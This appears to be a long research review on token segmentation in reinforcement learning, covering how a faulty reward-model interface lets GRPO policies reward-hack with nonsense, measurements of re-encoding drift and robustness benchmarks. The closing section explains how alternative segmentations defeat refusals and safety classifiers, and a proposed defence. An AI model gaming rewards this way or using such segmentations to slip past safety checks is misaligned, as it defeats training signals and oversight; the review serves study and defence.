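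The training records point to a further weakness in the weights. The average discrepancy fell from 2.7 at the start of STAR-GRPO training to −7.5 at the end, because the responses improved as text but the observed route still passed them to the reward model as scrambled strings. The study reports one threshold for the whole run. If the trusted responses resembled the first training batch, the observed score of a typical response could have risen by ten points by the end without lowering its weight. This was harmless while the canonical score was the reward, but a developer who kept the observed score as the reward would need to recalibrate with fresh trusted responses as the policy changed, which the general STAR-GRPO protocol provides for.

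The weights are more useful when no better score can replace the flawed one. In the study's medical question-answering experiment, the policy was Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o-mini judged answers with the checklist, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged them without it. STAR-GRPO kept the checklist score as the reward and used the difference between the two ratings only to set the weights. The weights were much more active in this experiment, and their typical value was between 0.7 and 0.9 for most of the run.

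Claude Sonnet 4.6, a third model that took no part in training, graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average grade was 0.317 for STAR-GRPO and 0.271 for ordinary GRPO. The checklist judge's own score was slightly lower under STAR-GRPO (0.549 against 0.564), so the method gave up a little of the training score for answers that an outside judge rated higher. The gain may not come entirely from the weights, because ordinary GRPO counted failed calls to the judge as a reward of zero, while STAR-GRPO ignored them. This experiment supports the idea of checking one score against another, but the flaw it addresses is in how the judge interprets the text and is unrelated to tokens.

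### Faulty interfaces and brittle reward models

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* that leading reward models can score gibberish higher than answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, even when the gibberish reaches them as ordinary text. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave this gibberish an average score of 16.86, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers and −7.94 for random gibberish. Giving the reward model ordinary text is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of reward hacking.

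A faulty interface and a brittle reward model need different fixes. If the interface is faulty, the reward model receives something other than what the policy wrote, and the developer can fix this by decoding the response and encoding its text again. A brittle reward model misjudges text even when it receives it correctly. Encoding the text again doesn't help with that, and neither do STAR-GRPO's weights, because both of its scores share the error. A developer would need a different kind of check, such as a second judge or a person who reads a sample of the highest-scoring responses, since gibberish is easy for a reader to spot.

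Reward models give random gibberish low scores, so a policy would not earn high reward by degenerating into most kinds of nonsense. Only particular nonsensical strings score high, and a policy that starts from fluent language will seldom write anything like them.

The control run is consistent with this. Its canonical score of about 6.2 is below GPT-5's average under the same reward model on the same kind of validation prompts, and far below the score of the successful gibberish. After 855 updates on a clean interface, the policy had probably not found such gibberish.

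A faulty interface makes exploits easier to find. Before training, the policy's answers averaged about 3.1 when the reward model received them as text and −1.9 when it received the bare IDs. With text, a sensible answer already gets a decent reward and a better one gets more, so training can raise the reward by improving the answers. With bare IDs, every answer reaches the reward model scrambled and good writing loses its advantage, so from the first update GRPO reinforces whichever kind of nonsense scores best. This explanation is inferred from the scores, but it would account for the rapid exploitation in the bare-ID run and its apparent absence in the text run. It also suggests that an interface fault can expose brittleness in the reward model that the policy would otherwise have been unlikely to reach.

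### From a supplied fault to an accidental one

Tian and colleagues built the faulty interface themselves. Their policy could not change how its output reached the reward model, and it did not need to discover that this route was unusual. The runs show that ordinary GRPO exploits such a fault when one is present, with a small policy, a standard learning rate and no special encouragement. They do not show a policy finding a token-level weakness in a pipeline its developers believed to be sound.

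How often developers create the fault by accident depends on their software, and some training libraries guard against it. Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the manual for a related training method, specifies that the program loads each reward model's own tokenizer unless the user supplies another. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists only one tokenizer parameter, with no separate one for the reward model. The default policy and reward model are both versions of Pythia-160m, a small research model, so the same token IDs mean the same strings in both. A user who substituted a reward model from another family would have to check how responses are passed to it.

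The fault could arise more directly in verl, an open-source training library. According to verl's *Config Explanation*, the program should decode a response to plain text before scoring if the policy and the reward model have different chat templates, the formats that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the templates match, the user can switch this step off. But two models can share a template and have different vocabularies, and the manual's condition covers only the template. A developer who followed it exactly with such a pair could reproduce the faulty interface by accident.

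A handful of searches of research papers and the web found no report of a production training run with this failure. That is weak evidence of its absence, since companies publish little about training runs that went wrong. Developers would also be likely to catch it early. A reward model that receives scrambled text gives poor scores to good answers from the first update, and a policy that exploits the fault soon fills every response to the length limit. Anyone who read a few of those responses would probably notice.

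The problem is harder to notice when the policy and the reward model share a vocabulary. Passing token IDs directly between them, without converting to text and retokenizing, saves some computation and preserves each ID's meaning, but it also gives the reward model the policy's own segmentation. If the reward model scored some unusual splits higher, the policy could exploit this, and neither the length of its responses nor their text might reveal it. The STAR-GRPO experiment does not settle whether this happens, because its two models had different vocabularies.

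## Measurements of re-encoding inside reinforcement learning

A policy can drift towards an unusual segmentation only if the trainer updates on the tokens the policy sampled. Many training programs convert those tokens to text and back before the update, which changes some of them. Dong and Qin measured how often tokens change and how much that affects an update.

### How the tokens change

Re-encoding can move the boundary between two tokens as well as merge them. If a policy writes "HAVING" as "H" + "AVING", a trainer that tokenizes the word again may get "HAV" + "ING", neither of which the policy sampled. This example comes from *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft framework for training agents. It appeared on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

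The default chat templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any reasoning that the model wrote before the latest user message, according to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which explains how the training framework Miles handles tokens. Some agent programs present terminal output as a user message, so the template removes more of the reasoning from the same task after each new output. A trainer that applies the template to the finished conversation then lacks some of the reasoning that was in the context when the policy sampled its earlier answers.

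Some programs that rewrite tool requests not only change their spacing but also repair invalid requests. According to the vLLM post, this hides the policy's mistakes from the trainer, so training cannot correct them.

Template changes and rewritten requests usually alter the text, so a reader could find them by comparing the versions. Dong and Qin constructed six template cases and nine tool-request cases. The text changed in four of the template cases and all nine tool-request cases. In the other two template cases, neither the text nor the tokens changed. Only plain decoding and re-encoding produced differences that a reader of the text could not detect.

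Changing one token also affects the probabilities of later tokens, because a model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it. Some trainers correct for numerical mismatches between the sampling and training software by comparing the probabilities that each computes for a token. This comparison requires the same token on both sides, which re-encoding does not guarantee.

### Carrying the token IDs through

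A trainer can preserve the sampled token IDs only if it receives them. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them alongside the text, an option its developers built with the Agent Lightning team. *ProRL Agent* runs the agent as a separate service that sends token sequences instead of text to the trainer.

Hugging Face reduces the method to one rule: the program should never re-encode tokens it has decoded. The program decodes a response only to find and run tool requests. It then tokenizes the tool's result and appends the new IDs to the stored ones. This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier part of the rendered conversation unchanged. Eighteen of the 19 model families that Hugging Face checked met this condition, and the exception, Qwen3, needed a one-line change to its template.

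Agent programs that manage their own message history make this harder. In Miles, a server stores the sampled IDs, compares each incoming message with the stored version and reuses the IDs if they match. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes the trade-off in how strict the comparison is. An exact comparison rejects a valid history over a trivial formatting change. The loosest built-in setting compares only the speaker and the visible text, so the trainer may keep a tool request that the agent never made.

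He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that restoring the original tokens can introduce an error. Suppose the model writes "H" + "AVING", and the agent program sends the word back as text for the next step. The model then receives "HAV" + "ING" as context. If the trainer puts "H" + "AVING" back into that context, it evaluates the next response using a context the model never received. Agent Lightning therefore joins two steps into one training sequence only when their tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new sequence.

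In its coding-agent runs, only 36% of rollouts stayed in one sequence, and the average rollout produced 2.4 sequences. Summaries of earlier context and sub-agents caused some of these breaks, so these figures do not measure re-encoding alone.

These breaks can make an update depend on segmentation even when the reward depends only on text. In an example from He et al., one rollout succeeds with reward 1 and another fails with reward 0. If the successful rollout breaks into three sequences and the trainer averages over sequences, the baseline rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Before scaling, the advantage per sequence then falls from 1/2 to 1/4 for the success and from −1/2 to −3/4 for the failure. He et al. recommend averaging over rollouts instead, so that the baseline doesn't depend on segmentation.

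### How far a split moves one update

Dong and Qin isolated the effect of segmentation by computing several updates from the same saved state of a model. They first computed an update on a batch of eight rollouts, using the tokens as sampled. They then returned to the saved state, split some of the tokens into two vocabulary items each, and computed the update again with the same text, rewards and advantages.

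They divided the distance between the two updates by the updates' average length, which gives a displacement c. It is 0 for identical updates, about 1.41 for perpendicular updates of equal length and 2 for opposite ones. For comparison, they computed a further update on eight different rollouts from the same task, with no tokens split. Their main measure is

R = (mean c between the original and split versions) / (mean c between the original and different batches).

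An R of 1 means that splitting tokens moves the update as far as replacing the whole batch. That is a demanding standard because updates from different batches had little in common. In the main setting, their mean displacement was 1.16, and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, was 0.308.

In the main setting, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, was trained to add three-digit numbers. Splitting one randomly chosen token per rollout, or about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556. The split left the text unchanged but moved the update more than half as far as entirely different data did.

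The effect grew with the share of tokens split in all four models:

| Model | R at 3% of tokens split | R at 10% | R at about a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The Qwen models, which share a vocabulary, showed no clear trend with size. Llama had the lowest values, but one model is not enough to tell whether its vocabulary is the reason. R also rose with the share of split tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

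R also varied with the position of the split. With one split per rollout, R was 0.715 for the earliest token that could be split and 0.433 for the latest. An early split changes the context for more of the response, but this may not fully explain the gap, because Dong and Qin found that the share of the response after the first split predicted R less well than the share of tokens split. The early and late tokens were also different words with different probabilities, so position may not be the only cause.

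Part of the effect comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns a gradient into a parameter change. Dong and Qin used AdamW, which initially moves every parameter by about the same amount however small its gradient is, and this can exaggerate a small edit. On the gradient alone, R for one random split fell from 0.556 to 0.426. The choice of trainable parameters also mattered. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When Dong and Qin trained the whole model instead, the average R over six split rates fell from 0.764 to 0.511.

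### Whether the changes add up

Large displacements would matter little over a training run if they pointed in random directions. Dong and Qin therefore compared displacements from different batches at the same saved state. Their alignment measure, ρ, is the average dot product between two batches' displacements, divided by the average squared length of a displacement. It is 0 if the displacements share no direction and 1 if they are identical.

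ρ was 0.026 with 3% of tokens split, 0.067 with 10%, and 0.145 with a third. Splitting only the earliest eligible token in each rollout gave 0.160. Replacing the batch caused displacements with a ρ of about 0.01. The value at 3% is too close to this to be strong evidence by itself, but ρ rose with the share of tokens split in all five repetitions of the experiment.

Even when ρ is small, the displacements' shared direction can contribute more to their sum than their independent parts do, given enough batches. If the average size and alignment stay the same, this happens once the number of batches exceeds 1 + 1/ρ, which is about 8 at ρ = 0.145 and about 40 at ρ = 0.026. The displacements were still aligned after 64 preliminary updates, with ρ at 0.092. Dong and Qin did not measure whether the shared direction stayed the same during training, so the displacements might still cancel over a full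 run. A shared direction in the parameter changes also does not establish whether the policy would write more split tokens.

Batch size may matter too. Larger batches average out batch-to-batch differences but not the shared part of the displacement, so they should increase R. Dong and Qin predict that R for one random split would double at about 652 rollouts per batch, but they did not test this.

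### How often re-encoding changes anything

In all these experiments, Dong and Qin chose how many tokens to split. To find the natural rate, they sampled 2,048 responses from each of the four models in each of three settings (addition, GSM8K, and GSM8K with a chat template), then decoded and re-encoded them.

Re-encoding changed 4.1% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses on GSM8K, and 5.2% with the chat template. It changed at most 0.39% of responses in every other combination of model and setting. Affected responses differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so changed tokens never exceeded 0.08% of those sampled. The lowest split rate in the experiments was 3%, nearly 40 times that share.

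Sensitivity can be high even when natural edits are rare, because R describes what happens after someone makes an edit, while the audit counts how many edits occur. Low token probability may explain both. In a softmax, an update moves a sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. If "The" has probability 0.95 and "T" has probability 0.001, the factors are 0.05 and 0.999, so the factor for "T" is about 20 times as large. A split that the policy would rarely choose can therefore have a large effect when a trainer inserts it. This is an inference from the formula, since Dong and Qin did not isolate the effect of token probability.

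Natural re-encoding also tends to merge tokens rather than split them. Of the 274 altered stretches of text in the audit, 201 had fewer tokens after re-encoding, 65 had the same number but a moved boundary, and only 8 had more. Dong and Qin mostly tested splits because the rollouts contained too few places to merge tokens at a comparable rate. The few merges they could make changed the update by a similar amount per edited token as the splits did.

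### Effects on accuracy

Dong and Qin also trained pairs of models on GSM8K and preregistered their analysis. Both models in a pair learned from the same fixed set of 768 responses, one from the tokens as sampled and the other from a version with 10% of the tokens split. Each model received 300 updates.

The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The registered analysis excluded two pairs because this model finished below 10% accuracy, which raised its lead to 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6). But that rule favours the model by removing pairs in which it did badly, and it trailed in both excluded pairs. The result from all 18 pairs is therefore the better guide. It suggests that splitting is a disadvantage, but the average effect could be zero.

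When both models trained on unsplit tokens and differed only in batch order, the gap in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. With that much random variation, a small effect at a 10% split rate would be hard to detect in 18 pairs, and the effect of changing 0.08% of tokens would probably be even harder to detect.

These runs do not test whether a policy drifts towards unusual tokens. Neither model generated new responses during training, so neither could sample an unusual split, earn reward for it and then sample it more often.

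### How often models write non-canonical text unprompted

The low rates in the audit come from short English answers. Dong and Qin's sampler also kept only the most likely tokens at each step, up to 95% of the total probability. Non-canonical tokens are usually unlikely, so this cutoff would remove many of them.

Rates of non-canonical outputs were higher in German. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) gave models the same translation, spell-checking and rephrasing tasks many times. Across these tasks and a mathematics test, 6% to 22% of outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 5% to 29% of those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were non-canonical. The same German sentence about a river in "südöstlichen Brasilien" took 26 tokens in one Qwen response and 28 in another.

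Longer outputs have more chances to depart from the canonical tokenization. Chatzi and colleagues prove that, for the common types of tokenizer, once a sequence becomes non-canonical, it stays non-canonical no matter which tokens follow. If each token had a 0.1% chance of making the sequence non-canonical, about 63% of 1,000-token responses would end up non-canonical.

Vieira and colleagues estimated how much probability several models give to fully canonical outputs when generating without a prompt. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply that only about 38% of its outputs were fully canonical. The estimate depends on a fast test that occasionally misclassifies a sequence, but it is consistent with a low rate of unusual tokens spread over long texts.

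Unusual tokenizations also tend to recur within a response. In longer German translations by an OpenAI model, Chatzi and colleagues looked at words that first appeared with a non-canonical tokenization and then appeared again. In 88% of these cases, every later occurrence was split the same way. A single chance split can become a consistent pattern because the model conditions on the tokens it has already written.

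### Preventing non-canonical output

Canonical generation prevents such splits during sampling. At each step, it sets the probability of any token that would make the sequence non-canonical to zero and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if two allowed tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a forbidden token has 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.667, 0.333 and 0.

Chatzi and colleagues put the tokens in a random order weighted by probability and take the first one that passes the test, because checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. If the tokens that pass have 99% of the probability, this method takes just over one check on average. For byte-pair encoding, the test usually needs only the new token and the one before it.

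The method reduced quality only slightly. The table gives results for German outputs that became non-canonical under ordinary sampling. Both methods continued from the point where this happened. Quality is measured differently for each task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Llama: non-canonical outputs | Llama: ordinary → canonical quality | Qwen: non-canonical outputs | Qwen: ordinary → canonical quality |
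|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6% | 0.72 → 0.70 | 18% | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Spell checking | 10% | 0.62 → 0.61 | 19% | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | 6% | 0.84 → 0.84 | 5% | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 22% | 0.37 → 0.37 | 29% | 0.63 → 0.62 |

The largest slowdown was from 0.020 to 0.023 seconds per token. The slight losses in quality probably arise because the sampler can block a token only after the model has begun a non-canonical split. For example, if the model has written "T" on the way to "The", the sampler forbids "he" but still allows "hing", because "T" + "hing" is GPT-2's canonical form of "Thing". The model could then write "Thing" instead of a harmless split of "The".

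Vieira and colleagues compare this step-by-step masking with a method that preserves the relative probabilities of canonical outputs. The simplest version generates a complete response, discards it if it is non-canonical and tries again. At a canonical rate of 38%, this would take about 2.6 attempts per response on average.

Both methods slightly improved the models' predictions of real text. For Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia articles, the average prediction error fell from 248.2 bits per text to 245.8 with masking and to 246.8 with the other method. On a second collection, which includes much shorter texts, masking made no measurable difference and the other method reduced the error from 161.5 to 160.1 bits.

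In reinforcement learning, masking would stop a policy from sampling the splits that training might otherwise reinforce. The trainer would have to apply the same mask when it computes probabilities, or it would compute the update for a different distribution from the one the policy sampled from. Masking would not prevent templates from deleting reasoning or programs from rewriting tool requests, so developers would still need to preserve token IDs.

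### What could make a policy prefer longer segmentations

Models can learn to write text with more tokens than the tokenizer would use. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on deliberately split versions of their own answers. This raised token counts to between 1.99 and 2.46 times the canonical number, with little average loss of accuracy, while the same training on unsplit answers left the ratio at 1.00. The training data supplied the split tokens directly, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the policy would have to sample such tokens itself and gain something from them.

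Rewards that depend on token count or token IDs could supply that gain. A reward for correct answers could do so only if splitting helped the policy answer correctly. Heavy splitting seems unlikely to help with mathematics, since FragToken gave lower GSM8K accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all four models, by three to five percentage points. A few well-placed splits might still help on particular problems.

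Pretraining on canonical tokenizations and any KL penalty work against drift toward non-canonical ones. A sampler that excludes unlikely tokens may also never produce the non-canonical splits that a reward could reinforce.

Developers could watch for drift by re-encoding a copy of each response and recording how many tokens differ. Miles already makes a similar comparison after each rollout, but it ignores differences that leave the text unchanged because it is meant to find software faults. Recording those differences over a run in which the policy keeps writing new responses would show whether they become more common. Dong and Qin's audit gives only a starting rate, because they sampled the responses before their training began.

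## Tests of trained models and safety classifiers on unusual segmentations

A policy gains from an unusual segmentation only if a reward model, a classifier or the policy itself responds to it differently than to the usual one. Researchers look for such differences by giving a trained model the same text in several segmentations and comparing the answers. Models keep most of their accuracy when the segmentation is random, but a deliberate search can find segmentations that sharply reduce it.

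### How much accuracy models keep

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which have learned from example conversations to answer requests. They presented questions from 20 benchmarks in canonical tokens, in a random segmentation and as single characters. The random segmentation splits canonical tokens into smaller ones, with every finer segmentation equally likely. The table shows what percentage of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

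| Model | Random: all | Random: multiple choice | Random: free answers | Characters: all | Characters: multiple choice | Characters: free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 85.6 | 90.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |

The models that scored higher on canonical text also kept more of their score, and losses generally grew as the segmentation became finer.

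These percentages overstate how much ability the models kept on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns part of the score. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the questions were split into single-character tokens. By the table's measure, it kept 43% of its score. But guessing alone would give 25%, so it kept only 19% of its advantage over guessing.

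All three models did relatively better on free answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a free answer gives the model time to recover, because it writes canonical tokens, which soon make up the most recent part of its context. In the multiple-choice tests, it had to name an option immediately. But the gap between the two formats is only 2 to 6 points, and the standard deviation across benchmarks is 4 to 18 points, so the choice of benchmarks may explain part of the gap.

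However, Chatzi and colleagues' measurements showed that models do not always answer in canonical tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes a related error in which a model that should replace a word returns the same word in different tokens, such as "un" + "bel" + "ievable" for "unbelievable". A rule that compared token IDs would accept this as a replacement, so the rule would need to compare text to reject it.

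### Where the robustness comes from

Models learn to answer re-segmented requests mainly during instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave requests split into single-character tokens to the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama, which had only been pretrained. At best, about a third of the words in the models' answers were common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". The instruction-tuned versions answered fluently.

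The base models had nevertheless recognized the words. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated a word given as single characters 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions failed when asked to tell a misspelled word from a correctly spelled one in single characters. The base version scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

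Zheng and colleagues conclude that base and instruction-tuned models both treat unusual segmentations as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds more misspellings, while instruction tuning teaches a model to reply fluently to requests in any style. To test this, they tuned a small Llama base model in several ways, gave it requests split into single-character tokens, and measured the share of common words in its answers. The share was 79% after ordinary instruction tuning, 7% when they left out the formatting that separates request from reply, and 18% when they kept the formatting but replaced each request with the opening of its reply. The model therefore needed both real requests and a clear boundary between the speakers to learn to reply fluently.

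This explanation implies that, in reinforcement learning, a policy might be less robust to its own unusual tokens than the benchmark scores suggest. An instruction-tuned model has learned not to imitate odd tokens in someone else's turn, but it may imitate those in its own turn because they belong to the text it is continuing. These experiments did not test this, because they altered only the prompt. Chatzi and colleagues' finding that a model usually repeats its own unusual split of a word is consistent with it.

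*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to test OLMo-2-7B at different stages of its training. Success on re-segmented prompts rose gradually during pretraining and jumped at instruction tuning, but so did success on canonical prompts. This suggests that robustness to re-segmentation grows along with general skill. At every stage, the model still failed more often on re-segmented prompts than on canonical ones.

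*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models text split into single characters and checked whether the internal states at each layer resembled the models' stored representations of the original tokens. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the original tokens were recoverable, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers then removed the component of the internal states that corresponded to each recovered token. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers and barely changed when it started in the late ones. Blocking the exchange of information between characters of the same token also reduced both recovery and accuracy. The models therefore handle character-level text partly by reassembling familiar tokens in the early layers and using them for the rest of the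 computation.

The amount of recovery does not explain why some models are more robust than others. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 54% and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B had a score of 70% but lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues found a closer relationship within model families, where early recovery was associated with robustness, but they found no single network feature that explains the differences between families.

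### Tasks on which another segmentation helps

For some tasks, a different segmentation works better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks that depend on letters, digits or code, segmenting the input to suit each task.

| Task | Alternative segmentation | Canonical accuracy | Alternative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
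| Finding words to fit an acronym | single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing a description of a program | single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Single characters give the model more direct access to spelling. The 33.7-point gain in arithmetic has to do with place value. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. The third group, 991, then stands for 991 tens, but in a number one digit longer it would stand for hundreds. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which stand for billions, millions, thousands and units however long the number is.

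These results make one route to drift more plausible. A policy cannot change how its prompt is segmented, but it can copy a number into its reasoning and group the digits differently there. If this improved its arithmetic, a reward for correct answers would reinforce the regrouping, but that would be a real improvement rather than reward hacking.

In the HumanEval programming tests, random sampling from the canonical prompt and adding small typing errors to the prompt each solved more problems than trying the same number of alternative segmentations. A reward for working programs would therefore probably reinforce these other kinds of variation more often than unusual segmentations.

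### Newer models and other languages

Zheng and colleagues worked mostly in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) used six benchmarks in 27 languages and found newer models less robust across this wider range. Under random segmentations, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 11.4% of its score with canonical tokenization, and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested, lost 23.8%, about twice its loss in the earlier study. When the text was split into single characters, the three models lost 16.1%, 20.9% and 41.0%, respectively.

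The studies differ in their languages, benchmarks and sampling. Ghosh and Jyothi sampled from all segmentations of a text, including those that move a boundary instead of adding one. To check whether longer inputs caused the losses, they repeated one benchmark with segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters too. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

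The difference between answer formats also reversed. Averaged over the relevant benchmarks, Qwen3-8B lost 16.0% on short answers and 9.1% on multiple choice, Llama lost 26.0% and 22.7%, and Gemma lost 11.3% and 9.3%. Only two benchmarks used short answers, and one of them was in mathematics, so the type of problem may matter more than the format. Even so, the reversal weakens the idea that a longer answer generally helps a model recover.

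Size helped somewhat, with the loss on the mathematics benchmark falling from 21.1% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 16.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version. All the models in these studies are small by current standards, and outside researchers cannot choose the segmentation when they test a larger model through a text-only commercial service.

### Average and worst-case robustness

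A classifier can have high average accuracy across segmentations and still do very poorly in the worst case. If 1 in 100 segmentations of a text misleads it, the classifier is right on 99% of random segmentations, but someone who independently tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding one that misleads it.

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model's robustness to random segmentations and to segmentations chosen to do the most damage. They used a spelling quiz with questions such as which of four words contains the most b's. A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on canonically segmented text answered 94% of the questions correctly when they were segmented the same way. Random segmentations reduced its accuracy by 29.8 points, to about 64%. The most damaging segmentations the researchers found for each question reduced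 it to 6.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

The search used the model's probabilities and the correct answer to move step by step towards segmentations that favoured a wrong answer. It examined only nearby alternatives at each step, so the true worst-case accuracy could be below 6.1%. The result shows that worst-case accuracy can be far below average accuracy, but the gap may not be as large on other tasks, because the quiz asks about letters and is unusually sensitive to segmentation.

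Reinforcement learning falls between random sampling and a deliberate search. A policy has no direct access to the reward model's probabilities, but training reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose a policy writes 64 answers to each of 10,000 questions and 5% of its answers are non-canonical. If 1 in 100 of those misleads a classifier that receives the policy's tokens, about 320 answers earn reward they should not. Training could make such answers more common only if they shared a pattern, such as an unusual split of a particular word. Steger and colleagues ran a separate search for each question, so their result does not show whether any one pattern would work across many texts.

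### Training on random segmentations

Steger and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model on many segmentations of the same text. They took 10,000 quiz questions, drew ten random segmentations of each, and trained the model to answer correctly in canonical tokens every time. With their best-performing sampler, the model still answered 69.6% of questions correctly under the worst segmentations the search found.

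The choice of sampler matters because a simple one never produces some segmentations. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two vocabulary items. It cannot split "revolution" into "re" + "vol" + "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because its first split would have to produce one of them. The better sampler, Uniform-K, fixes the number of extra tokens and draws uniformly from all segmentations of the whole text with that number. It can also move boundaries between the original tokens.

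Training with Uniform-K did not reduce accuracy on canonical questions. At its highest setting, which adds about one split per canonical token, accuracy was 94.8% on canonical questions and 97.6% on random segmentations. Accuracy was probably higher on random segmentations because smaller tokens reveal the letters that the questions are about. The trained model takes no more compute to run. Preparing the data takes extra work, since the computation needed to build Uniform-K's table of possible segmentations can grow with the square of the text's length.

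The method has a clearer downside when used in pretraining. Steger and colleagues pretrained a model with 50 million parameters on randomly split text and measured its perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Perplexity rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on canonical text and fell from 474.7 to 30.3 on split text. The model had learned to predict both split and canonical tokens, so it gave less probability to the canonical ones.

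A developer who wants to prevent drift should therefore be careful where they apply this training. If the targets include split tokens, the policy learns to write them, and a flawed reward could then reinforce them. Splitting only the inputs, as in the quiz experiment, avoids this. A reward model or classifier that outputs a score or label does not write text, so it could learn from random segmentations without this side effect.

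Even on the quiz, the search still defeated the trained model on three questions in ten. On a second spelling test, the training raised the small model's worst-case accuracy from 7% to 43%, but this fell to 38% when the search began from a random segmentation instead of the canonical one. Steger and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much a change of segmentation can alter the output of a one-layer network. The proof treats the change as a replacement of k tokens, but a split also shifts every later token by one position, so the bound probably does not cover splits.

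It is also unclear how far the benefit extends beyond the training task. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions in up to 30 segmentations each and tested it on the same benchmark in many languages. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random segmentations and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical ones, so the relative loss from random segmentation was almost unchanged (8.5% before training and 8.6% after). Most of the gain came from better performance on the task, although Ghosh and Jyothi describe the training as an effective mitigation. Training on the canonical version of each question repeated 30 times gave 73.7% on random segmentations, about one point less than training on varied segmentations.

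Examples in the prompt can help without any training. Steger and colleagues gave a Llama model with eight billion parameters five solved quiz questions before each new one. Its worst-case accuracy was 18.8% when the examples had canonical segmentations and about 50% when they had random ones.

### Refusals and safety classifiers

Safety behaviour can also depend on segmentation. According to Steger and colleagues, *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that a model's refusals can fail when the same request is segmented differently. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that some classifiers misjudge slightly altered text that the model they protect still interprets correctly.

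In both cases, one reading of a text determines whether it is acceptable and another determines what happens next. Refusal training uses canonically tokenized requests, so a model may understand a harmful request in another segmentation but not refuse it. A classifier usually has a different tokenizer and different training from the model it protects, so it may receive an altered word as fragments that it does not associate with harm, while the model still recovers the meaning.

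A provider that tokenizes incoming text itself avoids the problem with refusals. A byte-level model would also avoid it, because it has no alternative segmentations. Neither approach restores altered text to its original form, so the classifier can still misjudge it.

Schulz and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require retraining the classifier. It first tokenizes the text with a different algorithm, Unigram, which chooses the most probable segmentation of each word. This often keeps a familiar word whole even when extra characters surround it. The defence then looks up each piece in the classifier's vocabulary and uses the classifier's tokenizer to split any piece that is missing.

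Across six classifiers, the defence reduced the attack's average success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%, but the benefit varied. The rate fell from 79% to 30% for one spam filter and from 4.3% to 4.1% for another. The defence gives the classifier token sequences that its own tokenizer would not have produced, so it depends on the classifier's robustness to unusual segmentations. Anyone who adopts it would need to check that it does not cause more false alarms.

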